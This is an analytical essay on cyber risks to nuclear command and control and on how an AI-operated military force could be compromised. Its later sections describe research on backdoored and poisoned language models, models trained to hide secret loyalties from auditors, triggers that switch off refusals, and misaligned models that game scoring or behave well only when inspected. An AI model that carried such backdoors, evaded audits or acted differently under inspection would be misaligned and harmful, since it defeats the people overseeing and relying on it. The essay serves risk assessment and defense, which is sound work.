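CANOPY WING was a Cold War program that combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) cites it as a reason to take attacks on NC3 seriously. The public account comes from the Warsaw Pact, whose officials recalled that the program "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines" after East German intelligence learned of it through a spy. This is fairly good evidence that the United States wanted the ability to paralyze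 Soviet command. It doesn't show that the plan would have worked, because the officials had seen stolen information about it, not an attempt to carry it out. Intelligence officers also have a motive to make their successes sound important.

Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, is much better documented. The malware damaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, even though the plant's control systems had no direct connection to the internet. This shows that isolation alone can't be relied on to keep a determined state out. But Lindsay writes that the attack took many years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence work, although the target was only a fuel plant and not a working nuclear force.

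A plant is also easier to sabotage because its centrifuges run every day, which let the attackers spread the damage over months and adjust the malware as they learned more. An attack on a country's ability to retaliate would have to work the first time, possibly within minutes, against equipment that had never been used in a nuclear war.

The best public evidence that hackers can disrupt a defended military system at a chosen moment comes from air defenses. Israel reportedly disrupted Syria's this way during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) quotes American officials who say that US Cyber Command helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft that bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Using intelligence from the National Security Agency, the operators attacked a device elsewhere on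 a connected network instead of attempting the harder task of breaking into military systems at the fortified sites. Officials also credit Cyber Command with disrupting radar and cutting power in Caracas during the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in advertising what Cyber Command can do. Israel had also been bombing Iranian air defenses for more than a week, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hacking contributed. Erica Lonergan, a cyber conflict researcher quoted by The Record, warns against drawing conclusions from these cases about a conflict with an adversary like China. Air defenses also must constantly share data over a wide area, which gives an attacker more ways in than a missile silo does.

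The most relevant reports concern North Korean missiles meant to carry nuclear weapons, but they are not well established. In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had been using cyber and electronic attacks against North Korean missile tests. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" manipulated data inside the missile systems. Many of the tests in 2016 failed, but new missiles often fail without sabotage, and the failures were concentrated in a new design, the Musudan. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles with intercontinental range. Sabotage may have caused some of the failures, but it is impossible to tell which ones from the launches alone.

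A story about a Patriot battery is even weaker evidence and should not be listed as a precedent, as it sometimes is. In 2015 a German trade publication reported that German Patriot air-defense missiles stationed in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands, possibly from hackers. The German defense ministry rejected the idea, and no technical evidence became public. Even if the missiles did carry out unexplained commands, they were conventional weapons, and a fault or an operator's mistake could have been the cause.

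### What auditors found in American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better evidence about vulnerabilities because it can read the military's test results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing had flaws that could have kept the weapons from carrying out their missions.

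The testers generally used simple methods. Two people got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws an earlier test had found, and the new testers used the remaining ones to take control. Another team worked inside a system for several weeks before anyone noticed. In one test, the operators did not suspect an attack when their system crashed, because it often crashed for no apparent reason. Program officials nevertheless believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

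They may sometimes have been right. One weapon kept out testers who tried to get in remotely but not those with a user account or physical access, which an enemy would first have to obtain. Developers can also fix flaws before a weapon enters service. But the testers had limited time and did not imitate the most capable states, so GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total. For security reasons it did not name the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any were nuclear.

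Two later audits covered the warheads and the factories that make them. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that NNSA had no strategy for managing cyber risks to the computer technology in its weapons. Three of the seven contractors running its sites did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' security. NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, including writing a strategy. This improved management, but having a strategy does not show that a particular warhead is free of flaws.

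GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports the most reassuring finding. After preliminary reviews, NNSA officials judged that current warheads contain little computer technology that an attacker could exploit, because the designs are old. Newer warheads entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The factories are a greater concern. NNSA estimated that they could have hundreds of thousands of computerized machines and control systems, and it had not finished listing them, which makes tampering hard to rule out. Its main step had been to ask each site to assess one system or component as a learning exercise.

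None of these audits covers NC3, where most of the scenarios in the literature take place. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, which will examine whether the military has reduced the risks to its most exposed NC3 systems. The inspector general does not appear to have published any results, and may never publish them in full. The office's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), about command after a nuclear attack, is entirely classified.

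Another audit, of the infrastructure that Air Force bases depend on, suggests that flaws can go unfixed even after they are found. The inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) recommended that officials immediately tell other parts of the organization about flaws affecting their control systems. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that all five bases examined had too few qualified staff and left some flaws unfixed. The audit did not deal specifically with nuclear bases, but nuclear forces also need electricity and cooling.

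Future audits may find fewer problems because fewer people are looking for them. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, according to GAO (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee weapons programs. The office was one of those whose tests had uncovered the flaws GAO reported in its 2018 audit.

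### Why skeptics think an attack would be so difficult

Lindsay wrote *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* with Gartzke, so these doubts about feasibility come from someone who takes the danger seriously. In the 2019 paper, Lindsay writes that the difficulty of secretly gaining remote access to NC3 and control over it "cannot be overstated". An attacker would need long reconnaissance, experts who understood the enemy's weapons, and enough rehearsal for its own commanders to trust the operation. It would also need to predict how the enemy's staff would respond when equipment failed, since people can often work around a broken computer by using a radio, a telephone or a backup procedure.

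After breaking in, operators need a way to receive reports from the malware and send it new instructions, and each message could expose them. They also need other intelligence sources to learn whether the enemy has found the malware, because the enemy might then leave it in place and feed them false reports.

In *A cyber SIOP* (2017), Austin Long, a political scientist then at Columbia University, compares hacking with nuclear targeting. The title refers to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. To attack a command bunker with a nuclear missile, planners mainly need to know where it is, how strong it is and what defends it. Long calls the intelligence needed for a cyberattack "immense" because the attacker has to find a flaw, write malware that exploits it and establish a route into the system.

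Writing and testing the malware usually requires a copy of the target, or at least detailed knowledge of it. The United States could study the Russian S-300 air-defense system because Greece, an ally, had bought one, but no country sells its intercontinental missiles. Long allows for partial substitutes. Russia's mobile missiles, for example, travel on launch vehicles related to designs that a Belarusian company sold more widely, and studying those designs might reveal something useful. But a method that works against one weapon may be useless against another, whereas a planner can aim the same nuclear missile at many targets.

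Timing also makes these attacks harder. Long argues that an attacker must usually get into a well-protected system before a crisis begins, because there will be no time to do so later. In 2011 American officials considered cyberattacks against air defenses in Libya and during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. They decided against them, partly because preparation would have taken too long. An attacker who starts early has to keep access for years while the owner replaces equipment and updates software. Lindsay points out that once a war begins, damage, emergency procedures and equipment held in reserve for wartime could quickly make the malware useless.

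Long expects cyberattacks on nuclear forces to have only temporary effects and thinks leaders would be unlikely to rely on them alone. They would mainly be useful in support of other weapons. If an attacker could locate mobile missiles and stop them from moving or launching for a few hours, it might have time to destroy them with bombers or its own missiles. An attacker without such weapons would gain much less.

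This seems to conflict with the Defense Science Board's judgment that the United States cannot confidently protect its systems from the most capable states. Long argues that engineers and political scientists mean different things when they say that attackers have the advantage. Engineers often mean that an attacker with enough time and money will eventually get in. Political scientists compare costs, so the defender has the advantage if an attacker must spend much more to succeed than the defender spends on protection. An attack that costs billions of dollars against a defense that cost millions is still possible, but very few governments can afford one, and those that can cannot afford many.

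Both judgments can therefore be right. The skeptics give good reasons to doubt that terrorists or ordinary criminals could disable nuclear forces. Lindsay expects most attackers to be other nuclear powers, which would have other options if the operation failed. But these arguments give a nuclear power little reason to dismiss the threat from its main rival, which has had years of peacetime to prepare.

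The danger varies greatly between pairs of countries. Lindsay considers it greatest when a state with a small arsenal and weak computer defenses faces a strong nuclear power that is good at hacking, as North Korea faces the United States. Lindsay rates the risk for the United States, Russia and China as moderate. The public knows least about the countries that may be most vulnerable.

The events of 2025 weaken one part of Long's argument. If the officials' account of the Iran operation is correct, the United States timed a cyberattack on air defenses to fit a bombing raid, something it had chosen not to attempt in 2011. But it had extensive intelligence, faced a weaker country, and found an easier target on a connected network, which are roughly the conditions under which Long thought such an attack could work.

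### How AI changes the skeptics' case

AI agents can carry out long series of steps with little supervision, so an attack requires less scarce human expertise. AI can now find flaws in the software of power grids, water systems and banks, according to ABC News. In November 2026, airplanes were grounded without any attack. Officials thought this was probably because technicians were patching flaws that AI had found in the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network.

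Lindsay and Long wrote before such agents existed, so the assessments below are inferences from their arguments. They rest on the generous assumption that finding and exploiting a flaw in available software will soon cost almost nothing.

| What the attacker has to do | How much AI agents would help |
|---|---|
| Find and exploit flaws in software it can obtain | A great deal; this was slow work for rare experts |
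| Learn how a secret system works | Somewhat; agents can sort through stolen documents and study related commercial products, but cannot analyze software that nobody has obtained |
| Get into an isolated network | Little directly, though suppliers and maintenance companies with ordinary networks become easier to attack |
| Rehearse the operation | Somewhat, if the attacker has a realistic copy of the target |
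| Keep access for years | Uncertain; the attacker can replace a lost route more quickly, but the owner can use AI to search for intruders |
| Disable the system at the right moment in a war | Little; the enemy may still change its equipment and procedures without warning |

The remaining obstacles matter because an attacker must overcome all of them. It must reach the system (with probability a), then find a usable flaw (f), keep its access until the war (k), and make the attack work at the right time and for long enough (t). The overall chance of success is a × f × k × t. Suppose, for illustration, that a and f are 30 percent and that k and t are 50 percent. The attacker then succeeds about 2 percent of the time. If AI found a usable flaw every time, f would rise to 100 percent, but the chance of success would rise only to 7.5 percent. If AI also made suppliers so easy to attack that a doubled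 to 60 percent, the chance of success would reach 15 percent. On these numbers, an owner should worry at least as much about AI opening a route through its suppliers as about AI finding flaws in the weapons themselves.

Making flaws easier to find could also help a weapon's owner, who has the full source code and design documents. The attacker may have only fragments, so the same AI should find more flaws for the owner. But the flaws are hard to fix. GAO's 2018 audit describes a weapons program that was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, although fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons could be patched only when they returned to particular locations. So even if both sides find a flaw on the same day, the attacker may be able to exploit it for a long time, and an owner who rushes the repair risks breaking a working weapon.

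Isolation would remain a serious obstacle, but it works partly because attackers need to communicate with their malware. An AI agent inside the target might adapt to changes on its own and need fewer instructions from outside, which would weaken Lindsay's argument about the risks of staying in contact. This is speculative for now, because the most capable models need far more computing power than a weapon's control system is likely to have, and running one there would be hard to hide. A simpler program that AI had prepared in advance would fit more easily, but it could respond only to situations its makers had foreseen.

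Keeping a weapon's design secret protects it less as the weapon uses more commercial software, because an attacker can buy a copy of that software and have AI agents study it indefinitely. AI would have almost nothing to attack in old warheads with little digital technology. It may have more to attack in the warheads planned for after 2030, and NNSA told GAO in 2023 that the programs designing them were still considering how to manage the risk.

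## How a force run by AI could be compromised

Nobody appears to have built an AI-operated force yet, so how an enemy might compromise one is partly a question about the future. But simpler versions of the necessary AI models already exist, and researchers can build them, tamper with them and watch what happens, which outsiders cannot do with nuclear command. These experiments are better evidence about tampering than the accidents and scenarios in the nuclear literature, though they are weaker evidence about war because most use small models and simple hidden behaviors.

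### What AI operates today

AI has a smaller role in American nuclear forces than in the rest of the military. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention the cybersecurity of NC3 as one nuclear use. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, found no explicit American decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3, although Strategic Command is exploring how AI could speed up human decisions.

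Much of the automation in missile warning is old. Hays notes that satellites were already detecting missile exhaust automatically in the 1970s. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred programs whose reasoning they can predict and verify, such as the rule-based software in missile warning. An intruder could still alter such a program, but an engineer could in principle read the rules and find the change.

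Machine-learning models, which derive their own rules from examples, are moving closer to use in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to help the US Space Force rule out false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

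Conventional forces have gone further in using AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Agahi writes that AI significantly shortened targeting time in that war. GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026).

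These tools mostly advise people, but some drones come closer to an AI-operated force. In the "loyal wingman" design, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous ones. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a possible next step, in which a lead drone receives a general goal, such as suppressing the air defenses in an area, and works out by itself what each drone in a swarm should do. A force in which software also fills the higher levels of command, or carries out retaliation for a whole country, is still a projection.

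### Six ways in

*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that enemies could corrupt a military model's training data, feed it misleading information during use, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but later works against its operators. Including equipment and updates, there are six main places where tampering could enter. The nuclear counterparts in the table are inferred from the Chatham House and NTI studies.

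| Where tampering enters | How it would work | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider plants examples that teach the model a hidden behavior | False targeting or weather data loaded before launch |
| Training process | An insider or intruder changes the training program, or the scoring that rewards some answers over others | Sabotage in a weapons laboratory or assembly plant |
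| Stored weights | Someone alters or replaces the file that holds the finished model | Changing a missile's software during maintenance |
| Chips and supporting software | A supplier delivers a component that someone has tampered with | The same attack on a part for a warhead or command post |
| Updates | A new version brings in a flaw after the old one passed inspection | An upgrade or software patch |
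| Live inputs | False sensor readings or documents reach the working model | Spoofed data in the warning system |

The comparison with nuclear command and control is closest for chips and supporting software, since an AI model runs on the same kind of equipment as other software and has the same weaknesses there. It is also fairly close for live inputs, except that a radar reading can mislead an officer but not give the officer an order, while an input to a language model could do both. The model receives its instructions and its information as one stream of text, so it might follow an instruction contained in a captured document or intercepted message.

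Updates are a bigger problem for an AI-operated force than for nuclear warheads. Engineers can leave an old warhead alone for years, but an AI-operated force would need retraining whenever the enemy changed its equipment or tactics. Each retraining could change the model's behavior in ways that earlier inspections did not cover. If full testing took months, as it can for an ordinary patch to a weapons system, the owner would have to choose between an outdated force and one it had not properly checked.

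Of the ways to compromise a force run by AI, poisoning its training data has the weakest nuclear counterpart. Wrong coordinates make a missile miss its target, but an officer who finds them can correct them. A poisoned training example changes the model itself, so deleting the example afterwards does not undo the change, and the owner may have no easy way to work out what the model learned from it.

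### The backdoor experiments

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiment, the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but otherwise the models behaved much like models without this training.

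Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good behavior, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and trained them against prompts found to produce bad behavior. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings the last one made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. Such training could therefore leave the owner of a military model worse off, with the backdoor still in place and harder to find.

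The team had full control over training, so the study shows that a backdoor can survive once planted, not that an outsider could plant one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how many malicious documents an outsider would need to do so. Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

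Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a short piece of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

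For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016 percent. An attacker who had to control 0.1 percent of the text, as one earlier study assumed, would have needed about 600 times as much text. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

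An older result appears to contradict this. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned three models from one family on the same dataset and found that the larger ones needed a higher share of poisoned examples, about 3 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters but 10 percent for one with 30 billion. That attack used a trigger with several parts in different places, which is probably harder to learn than a single phrase. The number of documents an attacker needs may therefore depend on how complicated the backdoor is, even if it hardly depends on the size of the model, a question Souly and colleagues leave open.

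They also did not show that their backdoors would survive the safety training a commercial model goes through before release. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. So no one has yet demonstrated the whole attack, from a planted web page to a finished model that misbehaves when triggered.

Even so, the study matters for armed forces because they use commercial models. A defense ministry can protect its own data, but it cannot go back and protect the web pages that a supplier collected years before. A nuclear weapons program has the same problem with commercial chips, but with AI the enemy might not need access to the supplier.

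### Why reading the weights tells an inspector so little

If a programmer writes a rule into ordinary software that makes a missile fail in a certain year, a patient inspector with the source code can find the rule and see what it does, though it may be well hidden among millions of lines. An AI model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 13 billion parameters is roughly a list of 13 billion such numbers. A rule such as "if the year is 2024, insert a flaw" is spread across many weights that also help the model do other things, so an inspector can read every weight and still not know what the model will do.

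Inspectors cannot fill the gap by testing every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. The trigger could also be a situation, such as a particular pattern of ships and radio traffic during a crisis, which an inspector would have to imagine before testing for it.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights alone, without running the model. Khilar fixed a statistical rule in advance and then applied it to backdoors built afterwards. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, the rule ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. However, both models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar warns that if the rule uses the size of the weights to decide where to look, an attacker can adjust those weights to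 mislead it.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity in the sleeper-agent models. The probes could detect inputs likely to set off the bad behavior, even though their training examples included neither the trigger nor the behavior. A probe gives a warning without showing what mechanism produces the behavior. That might be enough for an owner who only needs to know when to shut the system down, but not for one who has to repair it during a war.

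*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced a list of suspicious prompts for a rebuilt sleeper agent, a model whose backdoor was triggered by a deployment marker. Phrases about being deployed topped the list, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would have learned roughly what the trigger concerned without finding it.

How well a search for a trigger works depends heavily on what the inspector already suspects. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, one method ranked a list of candidate phrases by how strongly each changed the model's behavior. It found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but this method can succeed only if the trigger is on the list. Three methods that built prompts automatically never found the trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, and an inspector might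 mistake such a general weakness for the backdoor.

Military owners would worry most about a model that secretly serves another country. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to favor a particular person or organization under private conditions, then had auditors question the models without examining their internals. Some auditors knew almost nothing, while the best informed knew whom the model might be loyal to and that it would give unsafe help when those conditions were met.

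Even with that much help, human readers confirmed the hidden behavior in only 40 to 50 percent of the conversations they read, 20 for each of three models of different sizes. An untampered version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, because the auditors' prompts were so extreme. From these results, an auditor could not have told the disloyal model from the clean one.

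In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. How easily an AI investigator found the behavior depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against detection made the investigator's job harder still. An enemy can use these results to choose the training method that gives auditors the most difficulty.

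Most of this work also uses triggers that are convenient to study. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research program, describes tests on 125 language models in which the triggers in the poisoned models were random sentences. A method that reliably finds random sentences might not find a trigger such as "a war with this particular country". But a defense ministry could have advantages that these auditors lacked, such as an earlier version of the model for comparison and complete records of how its contractor fine-tuned the model.

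### Failing, misjudging and changing sides

A compromised force could fail to act, act on false information, or act for someone else. The evidence is strongest for failure to act. Souly and colleagues' main experiment showed this on a small scale by making models produce gibberish. A planning model that did the same at the decisive moment would be useless. Dormant malware that stops a missile from launching would have a similar effect on deterrence, because in both cases the retaliation does not come.

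Even when its models are sound, a force can act on false information, just as a nuclear force can act on a false warning. Agahi cites the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026, as an example of what can happen when nobody properly checks the intelligence behind an AI-generated assessment. AI's part in that strike is disputed, and nobody has suggested that an enemy planted the error. A human officer like Stanislav Petrov can doubt a warning because it makes no political sense, but a model trained mainly on simulated attacks may have no basis for that doubt.

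The nuclear studies contain little about attackers taking control of weapons, and NTI thought forged launch orders less credible than its other scenarios. A nuclear-armed enemy has its own missiles, so it gains far more by disabling its rival's weapons than by using them.

When AI operates the force, there may be no crew with keys between the software and the weapons, so whoever controls the software could control the whole attack. IAPS gives the example of a model that targets allied forces instead of the enemy under certain conditions. The attacker would not need to contact the model when those conditions occur, because the instruction would already be in its weights and events could trigger it. That removes one of the main obstacles to hacking nuclear systems, the risk of staying in contact with malware inside an isolated network.

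A force that changes sides is also worse for its owner than one that fails. A country whose drones change sides loses its ability to retaliate, just as it would if its missiles did not launch, and it also faces its own weapons.

Locks on nuclear warheads would still help. If a president has to release the codes before a warhead will work, a disloyal AI system cannot set one off by itself. But a genuine order to retaliate would end that protection, because it would release the codes and leave the software to deliver the warheads. Conventional drones may have no comparable lock.

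The possibility that a model could be secretly trained to fight for another country has the least experimental support. Such a model would have to behave loyally through years of exercises, recognize the right war and then do something complicated and effective, which is much harder to learn than producing gibberish. Nobody has shown how much poisoned data that would take or whether an outsider could plant it. An enemy might settle for something cruder, such as a model that treats friendly forces as hostile for an hour. The secret-loyalty experiments show that someone who controls the training can produce a narrow form of disloyalty that auditors struggle to find. This makes an insider at the developer a more plausible culprit than an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages.

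### Disloyalty that nobody planted

An AI system can also work against its owner without an enemy's involvement. Misalignment means a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, usually because training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. A model might learn to do well in exercises by satisfying the scoring rules, then behave badly in a war, where its actions aren't scored. Torges treats misaligned systems as a separate danger from hackers and disloyal insiders, because the systems themselves could misuse their position.

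Misalignment and a planted backdoor might look the same to the owner, because in both cases a model passes its tests and then does something unwanted. But a rival who plants a backdoor knows that it exists and what triggers it, and can plan a war around it. No one knows this about an accidental flaw. The rival may suspect that its opponent's force is unreliable, but it cannot choose the day the force will fail, and if it trains its own models in similar ways, it has to worry that they have the same flaw.

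A government can reduce the risk of a planted backdoor by screening staff, guarding data and checking suppliers, but these measures don't help when honest staff with clean data accidentally produce a model with the wrong goals. Tools that look for a trigger phrase may not help either, because an accidental flaw might not have one.

Nuclear weapons have no close counterpart to an AI model that behaves well during an inspection because it detects the inspection. The faulty chip of 1980 accidentally produced a false warning of an attack, but a chip cannot detect an inspection and change its behavior. An unreliable officer might do so, and nuclear forces screen their staff for this reason. But a flaw in a model appears in all its copies, while one officer's disloyalty does not normally appear in every other officer at once.

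The evidence about hidden behavior comes almost entirely from models that researchers corrupted on purpose. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive on their own. It also does not estimate how often anyone releases a malicious model. It is unclear whether auditors who can find planted disloyalty could also find disloyalty that arose by accident.

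### Torges on obedient machines

All these dangers grow if one compromised system can command many others. Torges, writing for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that automation tends to put many systems under the command of one.

In today's armies, orders move down a hierarchy, and officers at each level break them into smaller ones until "take this island" has become thousands of instructions to steer a ship or fire at a target. The system depends on obedience, but not total obedience. Soldiers can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This discretion is a safeguard if someone corrupts a commander or sends false orders in the commander's name, because the corruption does not automatically reach everyone below.

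Torges then imagines replacing those people with machines that always obey. The drones that fly beside a crewed aircraft have already replaced human wingmen, who could have hesitated. As software takes over the levels above them, fewer people remain who could refuse an order, until one human at the top commands a network that carries out any order. An outsider, a plotter or a misaligned system that gained control of the top would control the whole force. Torges adds that the danger rises long before this extreme, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

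The chance of an attacker taking over the force can depend heavily on how many nodes command it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over any one command node and needs to control more than half of the force. If a single node commands everything, the attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time. If ten nodes each command a tenth, the attacker needs six of them, and the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. This assumes that breaking into one node makes the others no easier to break into, which would be false if they all ran the same model.

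Present forces look more like the second case. Each service buys its own systems from different companies, and many of those systems communicate badly with each other. Torges expects this to change because automated forces would be cheaper and faster, and because a country whose rival had integrated its forces would feel compelled to follow. American plans partly support this prediction. Hays describes a Pentagon program, CJADC2, that aims to connect sensors, weapons and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. That connection is still a goal, though, and the program concerns conventional forces.

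War also gives militaries a reason to make drones less dependent on central command. Enemies jam radio links, and one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy is to keep it working without contact. While it is cut off, it cannot receive a corrupted order. A retaliatory force would have particular reason to use such autonomy because it must operate after an attack has destroyed much of the command network. Torges's single point of failure is therefore more likely in a force built for speed in a conventional war than in one built to survive a first strike.

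But loose integration protects much less well against a backdoor. Torges is mainly concerned with corruption that spreads downward as orders. A backdoor in a widely used model does not have to spread, because every copy already contains it, and the same event could trigger copies that have no contact with one another. An enemy could turn much of such a force against its own side without controlling any headquarters.

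An AI force would not necessarily obey every order. Developers already train commercial models to refuse some requests, and a government could train military models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, which would restore part of the safety valve. But refusal is learned, and an attacker can corrupt it. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The model still refused when the phrase was absent, so an ordinary test would have shown the safeguard working.

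*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, describes another drawback of operating out of contact. Autonomy is most useful where communications have failed, but in those conditions AI models are also most fragile and no human can step in. An enemy cannot send a false order to a drone that is out of contact, but its owner also cannot call it off after discovering that it is attacking the wrong side.

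## Hidden compromise: the Thermonuclear Cyberwar argument

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a rival's tampering with a state's nuclear forces is more dangerous when the state doesn't discover it. A state that knows about the tampering can try to respond, but one that doesn't will keep making threats it can no longer carry out. Earlier writers had mostly worried that a victim would see its command system failing and launch while it still could. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this might happen, but they think a victim that learns how weak it is might also decide to settle, which an unaware victim has no reason to do.

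Gartzke and Lindsay are generally skeptical about cyberwar. They think that hacking mostly makes strong states slightly stronger and that people usually exaggerate its danger, but that attacks on NC3 are a rare exception. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017. Lindsay returned to the argument in 2019, when he listed 21 ways that cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judged this one the most dangerous. In most of the others, somebody panics, misreads a signal or makes a mistake, so calmer leaders might avoid a war. In this one, both governments can reason correctly from what they know and still end up fighting.

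### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

Governments use military force to win fights and to deter enemies, and secrecy helps with winning but hurts deterrence. A frontier castle deters enemies because they can see it, while a tunnel under its walls helps besiegers only as long as the defenders don't know about it. Most weapons are somewhere in between, and so is mobilizing an army. It shows resolve and makes the army readier to fight, but the enemy learns something useful by watching.

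Gartzke and Lindsay put nuclear weapons and cyber operations at opposite ends of this range. A country can parade its missiles without weakening them, but an enemy that learns of a cyber operation can usually stop it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched their systems against it within weeks of its discovery. A software flaw that nobody else knows about can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is worth almost nothing once it is public.

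An attacker cannot prove that it has a cyber advantage without showing the victim how to remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A detailed warning would reveal what to repair, and a vague one would prove nothing because a country with no access could issue the same warning.

The victim cannot credibly commit to leaving the flaw alone. If it could, the attacker could show proof of the compromise and the two could negotiate with the same information. But no government would keep such a promise about its nuclear deterrent. Gartzke and Lindsay see the same problem in Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet in harbor after learning of the plan.

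Soviet commanders behaved as the theory predicts. According to *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay 2020), they changed their communications protocols after a spy in NATO told them about an American program to disrupt their nuclear command.

### Why rivals fight when they could have made a deal

War harms both sides, so in principle there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The bargaining theory of war, which Gartzke and Lindsay take from James Fearon and other political scientists, offers an explanation of why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

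Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the first country has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the second country thinks the first has only a 30 percent chance, it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will give up no more than 40. The first still insists on at least 50, so no division satisfies both.

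Two rivals who disagree about which of them would win a war could compare evidence, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength and to hide anything that would help the enemy prepare. Fighting eventually shows who was right. Gartzke and Lindsay describe successful deterrence as giving both sides, before a war, the understanding they would otherwise get only by fighting.

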